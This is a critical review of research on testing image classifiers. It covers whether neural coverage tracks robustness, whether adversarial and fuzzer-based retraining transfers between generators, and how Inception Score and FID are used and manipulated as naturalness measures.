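In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, from the small LeNet-1 to ResNet-101. They attacked each network with FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few influential pixels. They then retrained each network separately for each attack, adding that attack's successful inputs to the training data, which gave 75 retrained networks.

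They measured robustness with two scores that don't depend on any particular attack. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an image that could change the network's answer. The global Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much the output changes per unit of change in the input, so a lower value is better.

Dong and colleagues then used Kendall's τ to test whether each network's change in coverage correlated with its change in robustness. Kendall's τ is +1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The only significant correlation was a negative one between one coverage measure and the CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10.

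This is evidence against the idea that higher coverage leads to more robust models, but it doesn't show that retraining failed. A correlation only compares networks with one another, so all 75 could have become more robust and τ could still be zero. The Lipschitz constant is also an imprecise measure of robustness. In the three-pixel example, retraining only lowered it from 3.5 to 3.45 but nearly doubled the input change needed to flip the prediction. The correlations for GoogLeNet models also often had the opposite sign to those for LeNet and VGG models.

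Coverage can also rise simply because a test set gets bigger. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, started with 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which covered 58.53% of a ResNet-20 by one common measure. Adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised coverage to 64.50%, slightly more than the 63.83% they got by adding 5,000 Carlini–Wagner images instead. When they held the size of the test set fixed, neuron coverage generally did not track how many errors a test set revealed. Kim and colleagues' surprise measures tracked errors somewhat better.

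### DeepHunter against FGSM and PGD

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested transfer directly, using PGD and DeepHunter. DeepHunter is a fuzzer that makes random changes to seed images, keeps the changed images that raise coverage, and changes those again. It can alter an image's brightness or contrast, or rotate, shift or blur it. They found that retraining with PGD made models more accurate on PGD inputs but hardly improved their accuracy on DeepHunter's tests, and sometimes lowered it.

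Yang and colleagues repeated this study on a larger scale. They kept the original three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and added EuroSAT, which has 27,000 satellite images in ten classes, at four times the resolution. They list 13 trained networks, from a LeNet-1 with 3,246 parameters to a VGG-16 with 33.7 million. They also added FGSM as a second gradient-based attack.

They began with Yan and colleagues' own procedure. It builds a series of growing training sets, each with more of the failed DeepHunter images that raise the original model's coverage, and retrains the original model on each set. Coverage rose along the series, but none of the measures of model quality improved steadily. (That is a demanding standard, since random variation between training runs can interrupt even a real upward trend.)

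Yang and colleagues then switched to the loop described earlier, in which DeepHunter tests the newest model in each round. They ran it once keeping only failed images that raised coverage and once keeping only those that did not. If selecting by coverage gives better tests, the first run should produce better models.

To compare the two, they used the Mann–Whitney U test, which pools the results from both runs, ranks them, and checks whether one run tends to rank higher. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two runs did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05. These are the main comparisons in the study:

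| Comparison | Outcome | p |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on failed images that raised coverage or on those that did not | No significant difference on any of 11 measures | 0.079 to 0.487 |
| Failures found by FGSM and PGD or by DeepHunter | FGSM and PGD found more | below 0.001 |
| Clean accuracy before and after retraining | Lower after retraining | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on DeepHunter's tests before and after retraining with FGSM or PGD | Lower after retraining | 0.024 |

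The coverage result is weaker than it looks. Eight of the 11 measures describe the adversarial images themselves, such as how visible the changes are. Only the misclassification rate (p = 0.245) directly measures how often the retrained model is wrong. Yang and colleagues also don't say whether the two runs added equal numbers of images. Images that raise coverage become harder to find as coverage increases, so the coverage run may have had fewer to train on. Even so, a large benefit from coverage would probably have shown up in this study or in Dong and colleagues' 100 networks.

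It's no surprise that FGSM and PGD, which follow the gradient of the loss, found more failures than DeepHunter did with random changes.

The transfer result in the last row of the table needs some care. Yang and colleagues report p-values but not the size of the drop, so accuracy on DeepHunter's tests may have fallen by one point or by twenty. They also tested six hypotheses, and a common correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold by six, to about 0.008. The transfer result, with a p-value of 0.024, would then no longer be significant, but the results for clean accuracy and the number of failures still would be.

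The drop may also come mostly from a general loss of accuracy. Retraining lowered clean accuracy, and a slightly rotated digit looks much like an ordinary one, so a model that has become worse on ordinary digits will probably be worse on rotated ones too. The study does not separate this effect from any effect specific to DeepHunter's tests. The evidence that FGSM and PGD retraining fails to help on those tests is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

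In the other direction, Yang and colleagues report that retraining on DeepHunter's tests did not fix the failures found with FGSM and PGD either.

### Whether rotation and blurring explain the gap

Yan and colleagues attributed the lack of transfer to the different kinds of changes the generators make. FGSM and PGD need a gradient, so they can only adjust pixel values. DeepHunter can also make changes that Yan and Yang call non-differentiable, such as rotation, and training only on adjusted pixels does not expose a model to these.

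To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues built two restricted versions of DeepHunter. One could only change contrast, brightness or single pixels, or add noise. The other could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur images. If Yan and colleagues were right, a model retrained with FGSM or PGD should do better on tests from the first version than on tests from the second.

Retraining gave no more protection against the pixel changes than against the geometric ones, though Yang and colleagues give no p-value for this result. The two versions found similar numbers of failures in the original models (p = 0.45), so neither was simply the weaker tester. Yang and colleagues conclude that fuzzers and gradient-based attacks expose different defects even when both can make the same kind of change.

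Differentiability is probably not the explanation. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the gradient of an average is easy to compute. Researchers have also computed gradients for rotations, as the rendering experiment below shows.

A simpler explanation is that training against PGD prepares a model only for changes within the perturbation budget. Making every pixel of a digit darker by 0.2 stays within Yang and colleagues' MNIST budget of 0.3, so a model trained against a strong attack should be robust to it. On CIFAR-10, the same darkening is more than three times their budget of about 0.06. Rotating a white digit on a black background turns some pixels at its edge from black to white, a change of nearly 1, which is far outside either budget. If this explanation is right, retraining could help as little against a large brightness change as against a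 rotation. Sorting DeepHunter's tests by whether they fall within the budget would be an easy way to check, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a breakdown.

### The 77-point gain in FuzzInsight

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) report a far more encouraging result. They fuzzed four image classifiers, trained on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Their fuzzer is a modified DeepHunter that imitates road conditions with changes such as fog, rain, motion blur, brightness and contrast. It has no perturbation budget, so that changes can affect the whole image.

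The fuzzer starts from test images that the model classifies correctly. If a changed image raises coverage, the fuzzer puts it back in the queue for further changes. If the model misclassifies a changed image, the fuzzer saves it as what the researchers call a corner case.

Vekariya and colleagues ran the fuzzer with seven coverage criteria, among them neuron coverage and several versions of surprise. They retrained each model on the corner cases from one criterion and tested it on corner cases from the others:

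| Dataset | Accuracy on corner cases before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| SVHN | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| GTSRB | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% |
| Average | 2.82% | 80.36% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.37 points on average. On CIFAR-100 it rose by more than three.

The choice of criterion made very little difference to these gains but greatly affected running time, which ranged from about 128 minutes per dataset for the fastest criterion to more than two days for the slowest. This is probably the study's most useful finding for anyone planning a fuzzing campaign, and it is consistent with the earlier doubts about coverage.

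However, it also weakens the claim that the gains carry over to unseen kinds of test. All seven campaigns used the same seeds and the same list of changes, and the criterion only determined which changed images the fuzzer kept working on, so the held-out images came from what was in practice the same generator. On CIFAR-100, the campaign guided by one of the faster criteria even reached higher coverage on the slowest criterion (79.83%) than the campaign guided by the slowest criterion itself (75.83%).

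### How selection inflates the gain

The starting figure of 2.82% says little about how fragile the original models were. The fuzzer saved an image only if the original model got it wrong, so the original model had to score close to zero. (It should have scored exactly zero, and Vekariya and colleagues don't explain the remainder.)

Almost any other model will do better on a collection of inputs chosen because one model gets them wrong, even if it is just as fragile. Suppose two networks, trained from different random starting points, each misclassify 10% of foggy images, and half of their errors are on the same images. On the foggy images that the first network gets wrong, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Replacing the first with the second looks like a gain of 50 points, although both still misclassify 10% of all foggy images.

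There are two good ways to remove this effect, neither of which Vekariya and colleagues report. One is to continue training a copy of the original model on ordinary data for the same length of time and score it on the same corner cases. The other is to run the fuzzer again on the retrained model and compare how often it finds a failure before and after retraining.

Selection alone probably doesn't account for scores of 80% or more, since a model trained on many thousands of foggy and blurred images should be better at handling fog and blur. But these figures don't show how much of the 77 points is real improvement.

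### Altered copies of one image on both sides

Vekariya and colleagues describe no rule for keeping all the altered copies of one seed image in the same set. Their retraining and evaluation sets, which they call "entirely disjoint", may therefore share seeds even if they share no altered images. If the retraining set has a foggy copy of a certain handwritten 7 and the evaluation set has a blurred copy of the same 7, the model can classify the blurred copy correctly because it has memorized that particular 7, without having learned anything about blur in general.

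Many retraining and evaluation images must come from the same seeds. To spread the changes over more seeds, Vekariya and colleagues introduced Equalized Sampling, which limits how often the fuzzer may alter copies of the same seed (100 times by default). With this method, 99.4% of the CIFAR-100 seeds produced at least one corner case. If two campaigns each use 99.4% of the same set of seeds, they must share at least 98.8% of the set. Nearly every CIFAR-100 evaluation image would then come from a seed that also produced an image in the retraining set. For GTSRB, where 83.1% of the seeds produced a corner case, two campaigns must share at least 66% of the seeds.

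SVHN had the lowest seed use (48.8%) and the smallest gain. This is consistent with memorized seeds contributing to the gains, but four datasets are too few to be sure.

The clean-accuracy figure has a related problem, because the seeds came from the test set. Vekariya and colleagues retrained the model on correctly labelled copies of test images, altered to show fog or rain, and then measured clean accuracy on the unaltered images. They describe the original test set as an independent benchmark on the grounds that it played no part in retraining, but that is true only of the unaltered images.

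Memorizing test images can't directly explain the rise in accuracy on CIFAR-100. The original model classified 7,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and only those served as seeds, so the extra correct answers must have come from the other 2,600 images, which the model had not seen in any form. But the seeds effectively added up to 7,400 new photographs to the original training set of 40,000, which should help a classifier in general. Retraining on altered copies of nearly every image the model used to get right also left it little chance to forget them. An ordinary developer who retrained a model on corner cases and then tested the model on new photographs would not have this second advantage.

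### TensorFuzz and its narrow choice of seeds

Vekariya and colleagues repeated the experiment using the seed-selection method from an older fuzzer, *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018). Odena and Goodfellow designed it to find rare errors, such as inputs that cause numerical errors in a network, not to supply data for retraining. It compares each input's pattern of neuron outputs with those it has already stored, and counts the input as new coverage if the nearest stored pattern is far enough away.

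Odena and Goodfellow noticed that recently added inputs were more likely to lead to new coverage, so TensorFuzz is much more likely to pick them. An input's weight in this choice shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each unit of time since it joined the collection. If one input joins per unit of time, the fuzzer picks the newest one 63% of the time and one of the newest five 99% of the time. This helps it find errors quickly, but it keeps returning to descendants of the same few seeds.

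Vekariya and colleagues used a version that chooses among the five newest inputs and one random one. On average, 6.99% of the seeds produced a corner case with it, compared with 64.61% for DeepHunter's selection method and 77.58% for Equalized Sampling. After retraining on corner cases from this narrow selection, clean accuracy fell by 21.05 points on average and by 42.77 points on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 corner cases rose by about 24 points, compared with 84 with Equalized Sampling.

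They conclude that a narrow set of seeds makes the model overfit, and that a diverse set prevents this. That's plausible, since thousands of altered copies of the same few hundred photographs make poor training data. But using more seeds also leaks more of the test set into retraining, which improves the results on that test set whether or not diversity helps. With TensorFuzz's selection, about 90% of the CIFAR-100 seeds contributed nothing to retraining, so most of the clean test images were new to the model, while with Equalized Sampling almost none of the seed images were new.

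Splitting the seeds before fuzzing would separate the two explanations. The researchers could generate the retraining corner cases from one half of the seeds and use the other half for both the new corner cases and the clean-accuracy check. Or they could take all the retraining seeds from the training data, as Yang and colleagues did when they retrained on DeepHunter's images. Yang and colleagues found a significant loss of clean accuracy, whereas Vekariya and colleagues found almost none. The two studies differ in other ways, so leakage may not be the only reason for the difference.

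### Three attacks on a rendered object

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the best evidence that robustness can transfer. The study used computer models of objects such as airplanes and buses. A program called a renderer turns a description of the scene, θ, into an image R(θ). The description includes the object's orientation, its shape and the lighting.

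Their renderer is differentiable, so it can work out how each pixel would respond to a small change in the scene. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the scene:

∇_θ L = (∂R/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇ₓL

The last factor is the pixel gradient that FGSM uses. The matrix ∂R/∂θ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each property of the scene. If turning a bus slightly to the left would change the pixels in a direction that raises the loss, the attack follows the gradient and turns the bus that way.

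Jain and colleagues adapted three attacks in this way: a repeated version of FGSM, a variant of PGD, and Carlini–Wagner. Rotation was the most important change. The altered images mostly kept their labels. In a survey, 30 people correctly classified 98% of the objects they saw, but rated the realism of the changes only 6.35 out of 10 on average.

They retrained a VGG-16 network on images from each attack and tested it against all three. They also did what most of the studies above did not: they scored the retrained networks both on images made against the original network and on new images made against the retrained networks themselves. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy on the saved images and the second is the accuracy on the new ones. (The first row comes from two separate runs on the original network.)

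| Retrained on | Repeated FGSM | PGD variant | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9% / 54.7% | 65.7% / 68.5% | 48.5% / 48.3% |
| Repeated FGSM | 93.6% / 79.7% | 95.5% / 87.1% | 90.7% / 81.9% |
| PGD variant | 93.9% / 83.6% | 94.6% / 91.0% | 92.8% / 79.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 94.2% / 88.4% | 95.9% / 91.8% | 95.0% / 87.9% |

The retrained networks averaged 94% accuracy on the saved images and 86% on the new ones. As suspected, testing on images made against an old version of the model overstated the result, by about eight percentage points. Most of the improvement remained on the new images. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed and stayed at about 98% or above.

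On new images, the networks averaged 86% against the attack they had trained on and 85% against the other two. Jain and colleagues take this as a hint that robustness carries over from one attack to another.

But all three attacks search the same space. They alter the same scene through the same renderer and follow the same kind of gradient, differing only in how they take their steps. A network that has learned to recognise a bus from unusual angles should do so whichever algorithm produced the angle. The experiment doesn't show that retraining on rotated buses would help with fog or pixel noise.

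Jain and colleagues also tested the VGG-16 images on a ResNet-50 that was trained only on ordinary images. It scored 6 to 10 points higher on them than the original VGG-16 had. Replacing the network, without any retraining on altered images, produced a small "gain" of the kind that selection produces in FuzzInsight.

### When transfer is plausible

Retraining against one generator is most likely to help against another when both make the same kinds of change over the same range and differ only in how they search. The three rendering attacks and the seven campaigns in FuzzInsight fit this description. A model that withstands every change in the shared range will withstand whichever ones the second generator picks, but a model that withstands only the changes the first generator tends to pick will still fail against a better search, as networks trained on FGSM inputs with large perturbations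 did against PGD.

Retraining on a wider range of changes can protect a model against a narrower range within it, as a large pixel budget covers small changes in brightness. Protection against a larger change, or a different kind of change, depends on whether the model happened to learn features that the new change also leaves intact. Neither the min–max objective nor a high score on the first generator's tests guarantees this. The results for DeepHunter against FGSM and PGD suggest that such protection is uncommon, while RobOT's cross-checks suggest that it varies greatly with the tool and the dataset.

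## The 2020 neuron coverage study and its use of Inception Score and FID

Retraining on generated tests is worthwhile only if the tests resemble inputs the model will receive in use. In their 2020 study of neuron coverage, Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more errors, look more natural, and produce a wider spread of model outputs. They generated more than 200,000 images, too many to judge by eye, so they measured naturalness automatically with the two most cited scores from research on image generation, the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

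### The Inception Score

IS comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network (the generator) makes images from random noise while another tries to tell them from real ones. Training a GAN doesn't produce a measure of how good the generator's images are. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, paid people online to sort real images from generated ones, but the results depended on how the task was set up and changed drastically once people got feedback on their mistakes.

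As an automatic alternative, Salimans and colleagues ran each image through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For an image x, Inception returns a probability for each class y, written p(y|x). The average of these predictions over the whole set is p(y). The score is

IS = exp( average over x of Σᵧ p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) )

The sum over classes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction for one image is from the average prediction. It is large when Inception gives one class a high probability for that image and puts most of the other images in other classes.

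Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and two images with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5). Each image contributes 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37, so the score is exp(0.37) ≈ 1.45. If the predictions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score would be 2. If Inception gave both images the same prediction, whether (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1), each prediction would equal the average and the score would be 1, the lowest possible.

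The formula does not use the correct labels. If the first image is a dog and the second a cat, both predictions are wrong, but the score is still 1.45. A low score also does not always mean bad images, since a hundred excellent photographs of the same dog would score close to 1.

Salimans and colleagues had evidence that the score tracks human judgment. When they mixed real CIFAR-10 images with an equal number from their best generator, people correctly identified 78.7% as real or generated. When they kept only the top 1% of generated images by IS, that fell to 71.4%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Real images got the highest scores, and generators that had collapsed into producing a few similar images got low ones.

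"Improved Techniques for Training GANs", which introduced the Inception Score (IS), sets two conditions on its use. The set of images should be large, about 50,000, because the score partly measures variety. A generator should not be optimised for IS directly, because that would produce adversarial inputs for the Inception network.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

IS does not compare images with a set of real ones, so images can score highly without resembling any particular real set. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues saw this as the score's main drawback and designed FID to include the comparison (*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, 2017).

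They ran the real images through a version of Inception and recorded the features of each, meaning the list of numbers that its last pooling layer passes on for classification. They then computed the mean mᵣ of these features and their covariance matrix Cᵣ, which holds how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. They did the same for 50,000 generated images, which gave m and C. FID treats both sets of features as bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and measures the distance between the two:

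FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr( C + Cᵣ − 2(C·Cᵣ)^½ )

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5, FID is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Lower scores are better, and identical sets score 0.

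A score of 0 doesn't guarantee identical sets, though. If half the generated images had a feature value of −1 and the other half +1, their mean would be 0 and their standard deviation 1. FID would be 0 against a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, even though the two distributions have different shapes.

To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities' faces in increasing amounts. They added random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white specks, or replaced some of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose with every increase in damage. They also converted IS into a distance, which should have risen too, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or even fell.

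They also describe FID as consistent with human judgement, and Harel-Canada and colleagues repeat this when explaining their choice of measures. But the experiment compared FID with the amount of damage, not with people's ratings. People presumably find a heavily blurred face less natural than a slightly blurred one, but it is less clear how they would rank a blurred face against one with black specks, and the experiment didn't test this.

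### An attack that also raises coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues needed many test sets that differed in neuron coverage. Ordinary attacks barely change coverage, so they added a term to PGD and Carlini–Wagner that spreads activity more evenly over a layer's neurons. For Carlini–Wagner, the attack becomes

minimise α · L + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σₗ KL( aₗ ‖ U )

L falls as the model's answer becomes more wrong, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. In the new term, aₗ is the pattern of activations in layer l, and U is a perfectly even pattern. λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evening out the activations.

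Suppose four neurons account for 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a layer's total activation. The KL divergence from an even split is about 0.47. The coverage metric rescales the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and at a threshold of 0.2 only the first neuron counts as covered. If the attack changes the image until the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the divergence falls to about 0.11 and three of the four neurons are covered.

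The researchers applied this method to eight models. Four classified MNIST digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs (ResNet56 and DenseNet121), and two predicted steering angles from a car's camera (DAVE2 and a variant, DAVE2-N). Each test suite started as 100 random images, balanced across classes. The researchers produced 2,095 suites by varying the targeted layer, the attack's settings, and λ (from 0 to 100,000), and measured each suite's coverage at four thresholds.

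At the 0.2 threshold, the extra term raised average coverage by about 14 percentage points on one small MNIST network but by only about one point on each of the larger CIFAR-10 networks.

The attacks could also change images a great deal. The PGD budgets were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, or about 26, 51 and 77 on the 0–255 scale. Even the smallest is over three times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Changes of 32 are already plainly visible in such images, so many of the suites probably looked unnatural regardless of their coverage.

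### Coverage and naturalness

Harel-Canada and colleagues leave MNIST out of the naturalness analysis. They explain that IS and FID depend on the structure of natural photographs, which usually have a foreground and a background, and that naturalness hardly applies to heavily processed digits. This precaution is sensible, but it removes half of the models from the analysis.

IS also suits the driving images poorly. Frames from a car's camera mostly show the road ahead, so even a set of real frames may cover few ImageNet classes and get a low IS. Half of the remaining results come from steering networks.

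With two scores, two attacks, four models and four thresholds, there were 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness. If higher coverage made tests more natural, IS should rise with coverage and FID should fall. Harel-Canada and colleagues called a correlation strong from 0.7 upwards, and only one of the 64 was strong in the hoped-for direction. In 44, higher coverage went with less natural images. (They call all 44 negative, but for FID the coefficient itself is positive, because a higher FID is worse.) The 44 break down as follows:

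| Model | IS fell as coverage rose | FID rose as coverage rose |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DenseNet121 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| DAVE2 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| DAVE2-N | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | 20 of 32 | 24 of 32 |

Ten of the unfavourable correlations were strong, but only one of the favourable ones was. It was a correlation of 0.73 between coverage and IS for DenseNet121 under Carlini–Wagner, and in the same case FID got slightly worse as coverage rose. In 6 of the 32 cases, one score improved with coverage while the other worsened.

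So there is good evidence that raising coverage in this way doesn't make tests more natural. The evidence that it makes them less natural is weaker than the count of 44 unfavourable results suggests. More than half of the 32 PGD correlations were not statistically significant, and only 8 of the 32 were favourable, so at least 9 of the 44 unfavourable results were not significant. The claim in the text that higher coverage "invariably" raised FID is also incorrect, since FID fell in 8 of the 32 cases.

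The 64 results are not independent either, since the four thresholds are different ways of measuring coverage on the same suites. Some results also rest on tiny differences in coverage. At a threshold of 0, DenseNet121 already had 96.46% of its neurons covered, and the Carlini–Wagner attack never raised that by as much as 0.1 percentage points, but coverage still had a moderate correlation of 0.57 with IS.

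A more serious problem is that the attack settings could affect both coverage and naturalness. In the Carlini–Wagner version, a larger λ reduces the relative weight of the penalty on large changes, so the image can differ more from the original. The PGD correlations apparently pool suites made with all three budgets, and a larger budget allows an attack both to activate more neurons and to make the image less natural. Correlations within each budget would show whether coverage is still related to naturalness once the size of the change is fixed. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation, make no claim about causes, and don't call neuron coverage useless.

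For example, they compare two noticeably distorted suites. One had coverage of 0.29, an IS of 1.97 and an FID of 0.10. The other had coverage of 0.33, an IS of 1.48 and an FID of 2.96, and it looked clearly worse to them. For this pair at least, both scores matched their visual judgment.

Those FID values are much lower than the ones in the GAN literature. In the main results of Heusel and colleagues, the best FID for each image dataset was between 9.5 and 24.8. The choice of reference images probably explains the difference. An attack alters existing images instead of generating new ones as a GAN does, and Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a low FID as a small distance from the original images. If the reference was the suite's own seeds, an unaltered suite would score exactly 0, while 100 other real photographs would score above 0. FID would then measure how far the attack moved the set,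 which is closer to perturbation size than to naturalness in the sense of resembling the inputs the model would receive in use.

### Errors found and skewed predictions

The results on the other two criteria also gave little support for coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a defect whenever the model got an altered image wrong. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of such images in 2 of 64 cases and a negative one in 33. This result is partly due to the design, because the attack has to serve two goals at once. Its average success rate was 65% with λ at 0 and 35% at the highest λ.

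Coverage also correlated strongly with an even spread of predictions in only 3 of 64 cases, and negatively in 21. An experiment on MNIST suggests this is because unmodified images of the digit 8 tend to activate more neurons than those of other digits, so an attack can raise coverage by making other digits look like 8s to the model. In a suite with 30 images of each digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the model to classify 45% of the images as 8s.

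### What DeepXplore and DeepTest did to the images

Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether another generator could raise coverage while keeping its images natural. They ran DeepXplore and DeepTest on MNIST and the driving images, using their developers' published code. DeepTest is a coverage-guided tool from 2018 for testing steering networks, and it applies changes such as rotation and shearing. Neither tool's test suites showed a strong link between coverage and naturalness.

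Many of the images were also useless. Both tools had turned detailed driving scenes completely white and kept the original steering angle as the label. Nobody could choose a steering angle from a blank image, so retraining on these would teach the network an arbitrary one. With DeepXplore, the lighting constraint may be responsible, since it doesn't limit how bright an image can get.

Harel-Canada and colleagues write that their own suites have average FID scores 458 times "higher" than DeepXplore's and 3,887 times higher than DeepTest's. They presumably meant lower, since a lower FID is better and the sentence just before describes their suites as orders of magnitude more natural. None of their tables gives an FID for either tool, so readers can't check this against the reported data.

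"Lower" is the more plausible reading because of the all-white images. If the better of the two example suites, which has an FID of 0.10, scored 458 times higher than DeepXplore's, then DeepXplore's FID would be about 0.0002, and its images would be almost indistinguishable from the originals. That is hard to reconcile with all-white images in which the scene has vanished. The ratios also seem larger than they are because FID is a squared distance. In ordinary distance, 458 corresponds to a factor of about 21, and 3,887 to about 62.

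### Scoring a set and filtering single images

Ideally, a tester would have a program that discards the white images and keeps the rest. Neither IS nor FID can do this directly, because both score a whole set. For a single image, the average prediction is the same as the image's own prediction, so IS is always 1. A single image also has no spread, so its FID is the squared distance between its features and the average features of the real images, plus a constant. The image closest to that average would therefore get the best score, and a real but unusual photograph would score badly.

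A tester can use FID to compare two settings of a generator or to decide whether to reject an entire batch, but not to find what went wrong within the batch. Suppose again that there is a single feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images. Of 100 generated images, 95 match the real ones exactly in mean and spread, and the other 5 are ruined and have a value of 10. The set's mean is then 0.5 and its standard deviation about 2.4, which gives an FID of about 2.2. A set with no ruined images, but with every image shifted by about 1.5, would get the same score. The tester should remove only the five ruined images from the first set, but the second set has no particular images to remove.

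A tester can use these scores to rank individual images. For FID, the tester could leave out one image at a time and see how much the score improves, though this takes a lot of computation with a large suite. IS is an average with one term per image, so the tester can sort the images by their terms. Salimans and colleagues presumably did something like this to find their top 1%, and people found those images harder to tell from real ones.

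This ranking still doesn't account for whether each image's label is correct, which matters most for retraining. In the example with cats and dogs, a confident prediction contributed 0.37 whether or not it was correct, and an even split would have contributed 0. If a generator altered a photograph of a dog until it showed a convincing cat, the image could rank near the top and go into the retraining data with the label "dog". A filter for retraining data therefore has to check each image's label as well as its appearance.

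### How far testers have adopted the two scores

Both measures were already well established in image generation, and *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) still describes IS as a popular metric in that field. The clearest example of testing research borrowing these measures directly is AIGENT, a generator introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching* (Khan, Madhukar and Sharma, 2022). AIGENT first looks for a small change to a network's weights that would produce a wrong answer, then works out a change to the input that has the same effect.

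Khan and colleagues took FID from the 2020 study, along with its measure of how evenly predictions are spread. FID is their only measure of naturalness, which they define as being "visibly not very different from the original image". That is closeness to the seed, so a realistic photograph of a different scene would not qualify. They also used FID on MNIST, where Harel-Canada and colleagues had thought it inapplicable. These are some of their results:

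| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGENT | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.00011 |
| DeepXplore | 0.02 | did not run | 0.032 |
| AutoAttack | 0.248 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| FGSM | 1.73 | 0.071 | 0.43 |

On both datasets where DeepXplore ran, it had a lower FID than FGSM. In the 2020 comparison, DeepXplore did far worse than PGD and Carlini–Wagner, if "higher" in that paper means "lower". The two studies used different images and settings, so both results may be right, but a generator's FID in one study is clearly a poor predictor of its FID in another.

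The scores also depend on the kind of change. On CIFAR-10, AIGENT changed at most 12 of an image's 3,072 colour values, but by up to half the brightness range. AutoAttack changed far more values, each by at most 3% of the range. AIGENT's FID was about 400 times lower, although a few bright specks could be easier to notice than a faint change across the whole image. Khan and colleagues printed sample images to support their claim that AIGENT's look more natural, but they did not ask people to rate them.

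They also retrained networks on a mixture of adversarial images from all the generators and measured how many of each generator's images still fooled the result. For AIGENT the share was 42% to 51%, and for the other generators 23% to 46%. They take this as a sign that AIGENT's images are of better quality. It does show that retraining on a mixture left many errors in place, but an image can be hard to learn from without being natural. (The results also include a figure for DeepXplore on CIFAR-10, where they say it did not run.)

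One paper can't show whether testers commonly use IS or FID, and the broader evidence is limited. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 studies and listed how each had evaluated its generated tests. They found that 18 studies checked automatically whether the inputs were valid and 18 checked by hand. Ten studies, including the one by Harel-Canada and colleagues, did both, so 26 made at least one kind of check. The lists group all automatic checks together, so they don't show how many studies used IS or FID.

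Guo and colleagues list 19 studies that generated test inputs and then retrained a model on them. Eleven of these studies appear in neither list of validity checks, which shows how often testers skip checking validity.

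## Experiments that show where Inception Score and FID fail on images

The Inception Score and FID both depend on the Inception network, which adversarial inputs can fool just as they fool other classifiers. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used this weakness to manipulate the scores. They changed photographs too slightly for people to notice and got very poor scores, and they made images of meaningless noise that got excellent scores.

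### Attacking the scores

FID describes a whole set of images, but Alfarra and colleagues attacked it one image at a time. For each photograph x, they looked for the small change δ that moves its Inception features f(x) as far as possible:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with no pixel changing by more than ε

Each photograph was perturbed with 100 steps of PGD. Moving every image's features usually moves their mean too, which raises the first term of FID.

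To lower IS, they used PGD to reduce the probability Inception assigned to whichever class was currently most probable. As all the predictions approach a uniform distribution over the classes, IS falls towards 1.

These are the results, with the unaltered photographs as the reference for FID:

| Images | CIFAR-10 IS | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet IS | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
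| Attacked, ε = 0.005 | 2.62 | 142 | 3.08 | 3,013 |
| Attacked, ε = 0.01 | 2.50 | 473 | 2.88 | 7,929 |
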